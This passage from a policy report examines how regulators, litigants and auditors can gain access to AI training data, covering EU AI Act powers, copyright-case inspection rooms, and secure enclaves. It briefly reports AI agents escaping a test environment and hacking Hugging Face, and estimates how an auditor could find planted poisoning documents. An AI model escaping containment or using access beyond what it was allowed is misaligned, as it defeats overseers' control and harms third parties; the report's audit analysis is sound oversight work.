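The clearest right to training data is in Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act, which gives market surveillance authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data sets that a developer used for a high-risk AI system. Developers use validation data to adjust the training process and testing data to measure the finished system. High-risk systems include many of those used to screen job applicants, grade students or decide who gets credit. Regulators can view the data remotely, but only where it is relevant and necessary for their work.

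Source code for high-risk systems is harder to get than data. The regulator must show that it needs the code to assess the system and that tests based on the data and documentation were not enough. The rules for general-purpose models mention source code but not data. One likely reason for the difference is that developers of high-risk systems have legal duties about data quality, and a regulator could not properly check whether they had met those duties without seeing the data.

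In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments separate from the data protection proposals discussed earlier. It made the AI Office solely responsible for certain systems and added Article 75a, which allows the Office to do the following:

- Demand the data sets covered by Article 74(12). A developer can decline a simple request but must obey a formal decision.
- Inspect a company remotely or on site. Inspectors can enter premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff, and seal rooms or records.
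- Order a company to keep any data needed to assess compliance.
- Appoint independent outside experts and auditors.

Inspections could help with the identity claim, because inspectors can look for the data themselves instead of relying on what the developer sends, and can ask staff which version trained the model. Retention orders could also preserve records that a developer might delete, such as logs of a model's answers during reinforcement learning. On-site inspections are less useful if the corpus is on servers in the United States, since inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. The Office could still inspect remotely or demand the data by formal decision.

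The new powers cover only the two groups of systems that Article 75 assigns to the AI Office. The first is systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions including systems for critical infrastructure and some that banks, police forces or border authorities provide. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT belongs to both groups.

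A national authority would normally still oversee a hiring tool that a startup built on OpenAI's model. If the authority could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office would then have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant.

Timing also limits these powers. Christoph reported in May 2026 that the proposed amendments would delay the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Until those duties apply, the Office will have little reason to demand the data sets under Article 74(12). The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market, so regulators would struggle to use these powers on the corpus of an unreleased model.

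The Office can use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. An auditor could use it to assess a hiring system, but the Office could not pass it to authors for a copyright lawsuit.

### Could these powers reach a chatbot's pretraining corpus?

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, but this does not make ChatGPT a high-risk system. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include general assistants. The Office therefore probably could not use Article 74(12) to demand the pretraining corpus behind an ordinary chatbot.

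The answer could change if the same company sold a hiring tool built on its own model. The Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Pretraining sets most of the parameters the hiring tool relies on, so the corpus fits this definition. The company could reply that it used the corpus to develop a model, long before anyone designed the hiring tool, and that the Act regulates models separately. The definition favors the Office, but even if a court agreed that the corpus counts as training data, the Office could see only as much of it as it needed.

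Suppose the Office suspected that the tool ranked women below equally qualified men for engineering jobs. It would have a strong case for seeing all the fine-tuning examples about job applicants. It could also justify searching the pretraining corpus for text about women and engineering, but would struggle to justify copying the rest of the training data. An expert might find a pattern in the data that could explain the rankings, but Article 74(12) does not require a developer to retrain the model to test that explanation.

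The inspection power may offer another way to reach the data behind an ordinary chatbot. It covers "books, data and other material relevant to the execution of their tasks" and is not limited to high-risk systems. For example, the Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to push people into seriously harmful decisions. If the Office suspected a chatbot of this, inspectors could argue that they needed the preference data used to train it. Again, they would have a better case for relevant parts of the data than for the whole corpus.

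### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Christoph, while Meta has not. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains the commitments on evaluators.

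Under Appendix 3.4 of the chapter, the people who evaluate a model will receive information including "relevant training data, test sets, and past model evaluation results", as appropriate to the risk and the evaluation method. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent evaluators from outside the company. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' tests without permission.

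The commitments cover the dangers that concern many safety researchers. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A request to examine data about viruses or deceptive AI would therefore fit more easily here than under the Digital Services Act.

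However, the developer chooses the evaluators. They must have relevant expertise and secure systems, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the full risk assessment, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

The Code doesn't specify how much training data is "relevant". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of disclosure. They call information "dual-use" if it can serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes, as some research on viruses can.

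| Level | What evaluators learn about the training data | How it could help an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Topics and sources the developer excluded, dual-use topics it included, and subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Choosing what to test |
| Substantial | How much dual-use data there is, by language and type of media, and how much got past the filters | Assessing composition claims from the developer's figures |
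| Comprehensive | A detailed breakdown of the data, how the developer selected or generated it, and controlled queries of the data sets | Checking presence claims and some composition claims directly |

Charnock and colleagues think the minimal level is enough for what the Code calls "best practice", which they treat as the least that signatories must provide. Judging only from public information, they found no leading company that appeared to have gone beyond the minimal level. Even the second of their three overall levels of access, which they call the state of the art, requires nothing more about training data. Only the most experimental level includes controlled queries.

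The Code could be read as demanding more. It lists training data alongside system prompts and test sets, which a developer would normally hand over rather than describe, and a list of excluded topics is not training data. An evaluator checking whether a filter removed instructions for making a virus could reasonably ask to search the data for them. But the developer makes the first decision about what is appropriate, and the Code gives the evaluator no way to appeal it.

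### American disclosure laws and bills

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, covers any generative AI system available to Californians. Developers need only publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering topics such as its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data. The law does not give auditors the right to check the summary against the data itself.

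xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company's arguments rely on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to halt the law because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision by the end of 2026.

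The appeal could affect future audit laws. If the court decided that the Constitution protects even a general description of a company's data, lawmakers would have more trouble requiring access to the data itself. However, a law that gave only auditors sworn to secrecy access to the data might be easier to defend, because the company's secrets would not become public.

Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require developers to let anyone inspect their training data. A California bill, AB 412, would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on and give copyright owners a way to find out about them. Kyrychenko and colleagues reported in January 2026 that it had not been adopted.

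Two federal bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to supply information, which could include training data, on request. The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. Neither bill would give safety researchers a right to the data. The first would again leave them dependent on a government body to involve them, and the second would help only copyright owners.

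### What appointment costs a researcher

A researcher who wants to use the EU's powers over general-purpose models can apply to become one of the Commission's experts. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can choose experts through a public call and keep a standing list of them. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or select experts under the EU's procurement rules.

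Experts must be independent of AI developers. The Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any developer, including competitors of the one being evaluated. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but it could count against someone who has tested models for the leading labs. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff, so a strict approach to independence could exclude some of the people who know the work best. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the developer clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

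Appointed experts must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain strong security. EU law also binds them to professional secrecy, even after their work ends. The regulation gives them no right to publish their findings, whereas vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act must publish theirs.

The Commission also decides what the expert investigates. Suppose it appointed an expert to find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, and the expert noticed that the company's preference data rewarded answers that encouraged delusions. The expert could tell the Commission but could not publish the finding or begin a separate study of the data.

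The regulation's rules on experts apply to evaluations of general-purpose models under Article 92. Article 75a allows the AI Office to appoint independent external experts and auditors for the systems it supervises, but does not specify how the Office will choose them or what they may publish.

Members of the scientific panel have somewhat more influence over which questions the Commission investigates. They can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which may lead the office to evaluate a model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. The Commission decides whether to send the request.

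## What access have lawsuits and voluntary agreements given?

American authors and newspapers were searching OpenAI's training data while EU regulators were still waiting for their powers over AI developers. The plaintiffs got access through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must let the other see relevant evidence. A plaintiff can request documents, ask a company to admit specific facts and question its employees under oath. If the company refuses, the plaintiff can ask the judge to order it to comply, and the company risks penalties if it disobeys.

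*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. In February 2024, the Times asked OpenAI for documents showing how it had used the newspaper's articles in training. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the pretraining data instead of searching for the articles itself, and argued that federal discovery rules allowed this. The two sides agreed on inspection terms on October 4, 2024, more than nine months after the Times sued.

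### Inside the inspection room

A group of authors had reached a similar agreement with OpenAI in California shortly before. Futurism reports that this was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view its training data. The authors' representatives could use a computer without internet access in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. They could take notes but not make copies. A federal magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

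Two documents from early 2025 give more detail. The *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), issued in the publishers' case by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, covers data that Microsoft held. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) contains the terms that Anthropic and a group of authors submitted for approval in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

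| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Data used to post-train OpenAI's models | Training data and source code, with the scope to be negotiated |
| Who can enter | Approved lawyers and experts, named five business days ahead | Approved lawyers and experts, named three days ahead |
| Place and hours | A secure location chosen by Microsoft, 8:30 to 5:00 | Anthropic's San Francisco offices or another secure location, 9:00 to 5:00 |
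| Machine | A secured laptop | An offline computer with a directory of the training data |
| Tools | Enough to view and search the data; others on seven days' notice | Python and four common packages for data and text analysis; others on five days' notice |
| Response to a request for excerpts | Within seven business days | Within five business days |

Visitors must sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification and record when they enter and leave. The company may watch them from outside the room, but only to make sure they copy nothing. Visitors may not put training data in their notes, though the Microsoft order lets them write down statistics such as the number of matches. That order also requires Microsoft to make a reasonable effort to let programs run around the clock, which matters when a search takes days.

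To take an excerpt away, an expert saves it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. The company either releases it or objects, for example because the excerpt is too long. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

A judge can also order a company to hand over data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court in the California authors' case ordered OpenAI to produce the entire English Colang dataset, under a security protocol that the court kept secret.

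### Searching hundreds of terabytes

The publishers described their first three weeks of searching in a joint letter with OpenAI to the judge on November 1, 2024. OpenAI had set up several hundred terabytes of text for them to search. At four characters per token, 100 terabytes of plain English would be about 25 trillion tokens, though the files may have included duplicates and data for several models. The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of the publishers' works.

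The publishers also complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI had refused or delayed some of the software they needed. OpenAI blamed their consultants for overwhelming the file system with badly formed searches. It said the consultants had asked for hundreds of irrelevant tools, including software for audio and map data and some programs that did not exist. By OpenAI's account, the disruptions stopped once the consultants followed its advice on managing the machine's resources.

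Both sides spent a lot of money. The publishers paid for their own lawyers, experts and software licenses. In a motion asking the judge to penalize OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe repeated cross-country trips to San Francisco, where the law firms for the Times and the *Daily News* had no offices. They want OpenAI to reimburse them. OpenAI built the search system and says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Few universities could afford an audit on this scale.

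### The erased search results

OpenAI had given the publishers two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one). On November 14, 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of them, according to a letter from the publishers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. Without those, it would be hard to tell which dataset a match came from.

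The 150 hours often mentioned in press reports is the total time the publishers' team had spent searching since November 1, not the time it lost. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, put the loss at a week's worth of search results, while eWeek wrote in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* that the publishers had to redo weeks of work.

The publishers said they had no reason to believe that OpenAI had erased the results on purpose. They argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data, and spent another three months negotiating searches for it to run. OpenAI denies destroying anything. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI says that no actual data was lost and that the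 Times only needed to run the searches again.

On either account, the publishers had kept weeks of work on a drive that OpenAI's engineers could alter, apparently without a full backup. An audit agreement should give auditors storage that the developer backs up every day and cannot change without the auditors' written approval. It should also specify which drives are temporary. Auditors should keep their search programs somewhere else, along with a daily list of matches by dataset, file and line number. They could then repeat a lost search and check that it gave the same result.

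### What the inspections could establish

The publishers' matches proved presence claims about the files, and counting the matches could support a composition claim, such as how much of a dataset came from one newspaper. But after 27 person-days, the publishers still didn't know how many more of their works were in the data, so they were far from proving that something was absent.

A match also did not show which models had trained on the article. The publishers asked the judge to make OpenAI say which of their works it had used for each of eight model families, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that their requests covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million separate questions.

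Some data may also be gone by the time anyone asks for it. In a letter to the judge, OpenAI (2025) said that it had removed two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, a year before any authors sued over them. It later recovered the versions used to train GPT-3. An auditor who searched OpenAI's files before the recovery might have found no trace of the books and wrongly concluded that the model was not trained on them. Even when nothing is missing, auditors need a separate way to check that they have the right corpus.

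The two written protocols do not provide for retraining a model, so an inspection under them could not settle a causal claim.

Unlike most auditors, lawyers in a lawsuit can question witnesses under oath. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it lacked tools to search its training data efficiently. The publishers say an OpenAI employee contradicted this in April 2026, when they questioned him for the second time. By their account, he revealed that the company had already built such tools and used them to look for the publishers' work. OpenAI says the publishers are trying to "rewrite history". The public version of the publishers' motion blacks out much of the testimony, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

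### Why safety researchers don't see the findings

Courts use protective orders to limit who may see sensitive evidence and what they may do with it. In the authors' cases, the *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York lets a party mark extremely sensitive material "attorneys' eyes only" if disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm. The Microsoft order puts all the training data and any notes about it in this category.

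Suppose an expert working for the Times noticed that Microsoft's data rewarded a model for deceiving users. The expert could tell the newspaper's lawyers but could not publish the finding or warn a safety institute. The secrecy label stays in place until Microsoft withdraws it or the judge overrules it. The publishers could challenge the label, but they would have little reason to spend money on a finding that didn't help their copyright claim.

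Discovery also covers only evidence relevant to the lawsuit. Examples that teach a chatbot how to respond to delusions have little to do with whether OpenAI copied news articles. They could be highly relevant in lawsuits over harm caused by chatbots, and Goyal and colleagues report that these lawsuits are growing in number. A family suing over a relative's suicide could ask for the preference data on conversations with distressed users, and perhaps for any tests of how that data changed the model. A protective order could still prevent the family from sharing this evidence outside the case.

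### Access by consent

Outside a lawsuit, researchers usually need the developer's permission to see training data. Brundage and colleagues say that developers grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public, which makes it hard to find out who has been given permission. Their survey, described earlier, found hardly any access to training data, but did find private assurances from a company on specific points.

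An assurance can be useful if it is precise. "We did not train on your test" could mean that the developer searched every dataset for the questions, or that nobody remembers adding them. A more precise assurance would list the datasets searched, the method, the date and the person responsible. The auditor could then ask to repeat part of the search. OpenAI's dispute with the publishers over its search tools shows the risk of relying on a general statement about what a company can or cannot do.

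In 2026, OpenAI let three researchers investigate an incident in which its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked with them under contract. According to their report, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused mostly on the period from July 7 to July 13.

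Goyal and colleagues list the main restrictions:

- The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance.
- They could not query the main model involved.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues say this was the only outside investigation of the incident. They add that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, because the law covers only a narrow group of critical incidents, such as those involving death or injury.

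The review shows that a leading developer can admit outsiders to its offices at fairly short notice and let them publish a critical account. But it concerned the agents' behavior and reasoning, so it is not a precedent for inspecting a corpus. Six days would also be a short time for an audit of training data, since the publishers' team spent 27 person-days on searches and was far from finished. A fixed list of questions would work poorly too, because auditors often don't know what to ask until they have seen some of the data.

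### What an access agreement needs to say

An audit's scope should include a purpose as well as a list of questions. An auditor investigating why a model encourages delusions might start with the preference data and find that the examples came from an older model. The agreement should let the auditor follow that lead without negotiating again. It should also name the model versions and training stages covered, and require the developer to keep the relevant data and logs until the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge and to choose their own measures.

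The auditor's tools need as much attention as the data. The basic Python packages in the Anthropic protocol are enough for counting and searching text, but not for data attribution. The agreement should state how much computing power and storage the auditor gets, who pays for them, and how quickly the developer must install new software. A short trial on a small sample would reveal many problems before the main audit.

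Publication terms should give the developer a fixed time to correct factual errors and request redactions, after which the auditor may publish. If the two disagree, someone independent should decide, as the judge does in a lawsuit. The auditor should also be able to report an urgent danger to a regulator without waiting for the developer's approval.

The redaction clause should list the kinds of information that may be removed, such as personal data, security details or a supplier's secrets. Without limits, redaction can make evidence worthless. In the publishers' case, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about 950 per conversation. The judge called the data "unusable", according to the News Plaintiffs, and OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions.

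The three researchers at OpenAI limited this problem in their own report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Every audit agreement should give auditors the right to make such a statement, or to say that the redactions did affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

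The developer should promise not to sue auditors for work that follows the agreement. Auditors should accept liability, up to a limit, for leaks caused by their own carelessness. Without a limit, a small non-profit could not survive a claim for the full value of a developer's trade secrets. The agreement should also say how the developer and the auditor will divide the costs if an author or a person named in the data sues over the inspection, because a contract between them cannot prevent such a lawsuit.

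### What safe harbors would and would not cover

A safe harbor protects people from legal action if they follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to create safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also warn against a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm. An auditor who carelessly leaked users' conversations, for example, should still be held responsible.

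A developer can create a limited safe harbor by promising not to sue researchers or close their accounts. This would help a researcher who sends a chatbot thousands of unusual prompts to extract memorized text, since doing so may break the company's terms of use. The promise would bind only that developer, so a novelist whose book appeared in the results could still sue the researcher.

Lawmakers could go further and block some legal claims by third parties. A US law could protect auditors from copyright claims when they search a corpus in a secure room and publish only statistics. It could also let them break digital locks for AI safety research, which the Copyright Office declined to allow in 2024. But it would not override the GDPR for data about people in the EU, and lawmakers would be unlikely to extend the protection to child sexual abuse material. The developer would need protection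 too, since a data supplier could otherwise sue it for letting the auditor in.

Either kind of safe harbor would protect researchers who already have access, or who can test a model through its public interface. It would not require a developer to give anyone access to its corpus.

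## What can be verified inside a data enclave?

A data enclave gives an auditor the closest look at a corpus short of receiving a copy. The auditor can prove that the corpus contains particular material, measure its composition and, if the enclave also holds the model and enough computing power, test whether particular data caused a model's behavior. Proving that something is absent remains difficult because a corpus is so large. Proving that the corpus is the one used to train the model requires separate evidence, since a developer could load the wrong corpus into a perfectly secure enclave.

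The room where authors' lawyers searched OpenAI's data was an enclave set up for a single lawsuit. Statistics offices, health services and libraries have run permanent ones for years, so there are good records of how long access takes, what it costs and what goes wrong.

### From application to release

Many enclaves follow a framework called the Five Safes, which divides the decision to grant access into five questions. The table below adapts these questions from the framework's website, *The Five Safes*, and applies them to a training corpus in the last column.

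| | Question | In an audit of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible? | The audit addresses a real safety risk and has a legal basis |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Auditors have security training and no ties to a competitor |
| Safe data | Does the data itself carry a risk of disclosure? | The risk stays high, because removing names from web text rarely hides who wrote it |
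| Safe settings | Does the facility limit misuse and mistakes? | The machine has no open internet connection and keeps logs |
| Safe outputs | Are the results safe to release? | Results must not reveal private details, long copyrighted passages, trade secrets or dangerous instructions |

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) applies the framework in its Secure Research Service, which holds unpublished records about people and businesses. A project there has five steps.

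1. The researcher obtains accreditation and applies for approval of a project. Reviewers check its feasibility and ethics, and the owner of the data may also have to agree.
2. ONS sets up a secure workspace containing only the approved datasets. Depending on the data, researchers may have to use an ONS safe room or a secure booth called a SafePod, or they may be able to connect from an approved office or from home.
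3. The researchers analyze the data inside the workspace.
4. They submit the results they want to take away, and ONS checks that nobody could use them to identify a person or business.
5. ONS releases the approved results, which the researchers can then publish.

The median project took 50 working days to be approved, including the time researchers spent answering questions, according to ONS figures from October 2026. The median wait for the data was another 17 working days. These add up to about 13 weeks, before any analysis or output review. Northern Ireland's health-data enclave allows up to 20 working days to clear most final results, according to the Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026). Outside evaluators of AI models seldom get more than a few weeks in total, so they would need approval long before a model was ready to test.

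ONS counted 868 active projects in its Secure Research Service in July 2026. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports more than 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom about 1,900 were active. ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* says that ONS intends to run the service indefinitely.

### HathiTrust's data capsules

The closest precedent for copyrighted text is HathiTrust, a digital library whose search tool a US court ruled to be fair use. Its research center let scholars analyze books inside "data capsules", virtual machines with extra security. In September 2018, HathiTrust opened the capsules to its full collection of 16.7 million items, including books still in copyright (HathiTrust, 2018).

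Each capsule had two modes, according to the HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Specifications and Usage Guide*. In maintenance mode, researchers could use the internet and install any software, but they could not reach the books. In secure mode, they could reach the books but not the wider internet, and they had to save their results in a storage area that was not visible in maintenance mode.

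This design would also spare auditors the wait for extra software that experts faced in the lawsuits against AI developers.

The HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Policies* allowed anyone from a university or non-profit research organization to open an account, but only researchers at member institutions could apply to use copyrighted books. HathiTrust's *Data Capsule Terms of Use* required them to declare their intended use and the kinds of results they expected before starting.

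The HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) set the rules for output review. Researchers could take away word counts, lists of words that often occur together, and short excerpts showing a word in context, as long as nobody could combine the excerpts into a substantial part of a book. They could not take away pages of text, encrypted files, or binary files such as programs. Staff held back any set of results larger than one megabyte until they had discussed it with the researcher.

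The capsules closed on September 30, 2026, according to a notice from the HathiTrust Research Center. HathiTrust (2024) had announced that it would stop funding the center because many member libraries rarely used its services. The capsules were the only way to run computational analysis on HathiTrust's copyrighted books, and HathiTrust did not promise a replacement in its *HTRC Transition FAQ*.

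In August, *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026) announced a five-year, $5 million grant that may lead to a successor. HathiTrust and its partners plan to offer book data for text mining and for building specialized language models. An enclave for training data could have the same funding problem as the capsules, since it would have few users and need much more expensive hardware.

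### Sending code to the data

In remote execution, researchers write a program using mock data, and the data owner runs it on the real data, so the researchers never enter the enclave. Unlike a remote query interface, this lets them write almost any analysis they want.

OpenSAFELY, built by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, uses this method for patient records held by family doctors in England.

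1. The researcher receives dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but contains no patient information.
2. The researcher writes and tests a program on the dummy data.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the program on the real records, in the data centers that already hold them.
4. The researcher looks at the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer, but never at the records.
5. Two trained checkers independently review whatever the researcher wants to release. They can approve it, ask for changes or reject it.

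Most output checks take less than 30 minutes, and checkers have answered most requests in under seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). OpenSAFELY began accepting research unrelated to COVID-19 in February 2026, at £25,000 per project, according to the institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). However, one of the two companies that hold the records had closed access to its share by January, pending a funding agreement with the health service.

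Remote execution would suit many audits of training data. If no person reads the text, the audit is easier to justify under data protection law and fair use. The program is also an exact record of the search, so another auditor can repeat it. The main drawback is that auditors cannot browse the data. If they could read a few hundred preference examples, they might notice that the examples reward flattery, but with remote execution they have to suspect flattery first and write a program to look for it.

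### OpenMined's demonstration

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, to try remote execution on AI training data. They wanted to know whether an outsider could search a private corpus for dangerous biological knowledge without reading it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* reports the results.

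The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data and submitted it for review. EleutherAI, acting as the developer, approved the program and ran it on more than 200,000 documents. The program used a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a document a high score if it often contains a search term that is rare in the rest of the collection. It flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary to the evaluator.

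The table shows how well each search worked. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

No commercial developer took part in the exercise, and the example code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), describes the AI lab as fictional. The corpus combined parts of two open datasets with a non-public dataset that the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied for the exercise. The three biological agents were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous ones.

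The demonstration showed that remote execution can support a claim that certain documents are in a dataset, since the searches found relevant ones. But the searches missed between 21% and 43% of the relevant documents, so finding nothing with a similar search would be weak evidence that there were none. The team used a simple search method because it was testing the procedure rather than the search, and searching by meaning might have missed fewer documents.

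The team could calculate recall only because it already knew which documents were relevant, which an auditor of a real corpus would not know. OpenMined therefore recommends that evaluators measure how well a search performs before they submit it. They could do this by hiding known examples in an open corpus and counting how many the search finds.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

A commercial corpus is thousands of times larger than the one in the demonstration. Suppose an enclave holds one billion documents, and an attacker has planted 250 of them to give the model a hidden flaw. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, 250 was enough. An auditor could look for the planted documents by reading a random sample or by scanning everything.

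For a random sample, the chance of including at least one planted document is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

where n is the size of the sample, N is the size of the corpus and k is the number of planted documents. With a sample of one million, this gives

P = 1 − (1 − 1,000,000/1,000,000,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The auditor would have a 22% chance of drawing at least one planted document. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 12 million documents. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, and the auditor would still have to recognize a planted document on sight.

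If the auditor read all 12 million sampled documents and found none of the kind they were looking for, they could be 95% confident that the corpus contained fewer than about 250, but even 250 could be enough to do harm. Claims about the corpus's composition are much easier to verify. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of any kind of text to within about one percentage point, however large the corpus is.

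The alternative is to have a program scan every document. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it will flag about a million of them. Even if it also flags all 250 planted documents, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents will be a planted one.

The auditor can combine the two methods by sampling from the flagged documents. Reading about 12,000 of them, chosen at random, would take about 100 hours and give a 95% chance of seeing a planted one. If the program caught only half of the planted documents, the auditor would need to read about 24,000 for the same chance. After finding one, the auditor could search the whole corpus for its unusual phrases and probably find many of the others.

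The scan is useful only if the program can recognize what the auditor is looking for. It could detect gibberish, for example, but might never flag a planted document that looked like an ordinary news article.

### What a causal claim would cost

To test whether the planted documents caused the model's behavior, an auditor would also need the model's weights, gradients and enough computing power for data attribution and controlled retraining. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) includes weights and gradients among the things evaluators may need, but also describes a model's internals as some of the most sensitive information a developer holds.

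A standard rule gives a rough estimate of the cost. Training a model or computing its gradients takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model over text takes about two. The estimates below assume a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3, and a corpus of one billion documents averaging 1,170 tokens. They also assume that a graphics processor (GPU) does 400 trillion useful calculations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

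| Task | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the whole corpus with a small AI classifier (1 billion parameters) | 1,600 | $5,000 |
| Calculate gradients for a shortlist of 1 million documents | 160 | $500 |
| Calculate gradients for the whole corpus | 156,000 | $470,000 |
| Repeat fine-tuning six times, on 45 billion tokens each time | 36,000 | $110,000 |
| Repeat pretraining six times | 936,000 | $2.8 million |

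Six runs would allow three with the suspect documents and three without. The cost figures leave out staff, storage and failed runs, and reinforcement learning would cost more because the model has to generate its own answers. The differences in cost are still large enough to guide an audit. A university could afford to scan the corpus and rank a shortlist, and it might be able to afford to repeat the fine-tuning.

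In early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues estimated that training each of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars. At that price, repeating the pretraining of a leading commercial model six times would have cost at least $60 million.

Existing enclaves could not support this work. A HathiTrust capsule had at most 20 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, while the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes in a common format. The training corpus needs far more space. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) estimates that 18 trillion tokens need 90 terabytes, which is 900 times a capsule's storage limit. ONS allows machine learning but does not let researchers bring model files in or take them out. An enclave for testing causal claims would probably have to run on the developer's own computers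 or on a large cloud service.

### Who should run the enclave

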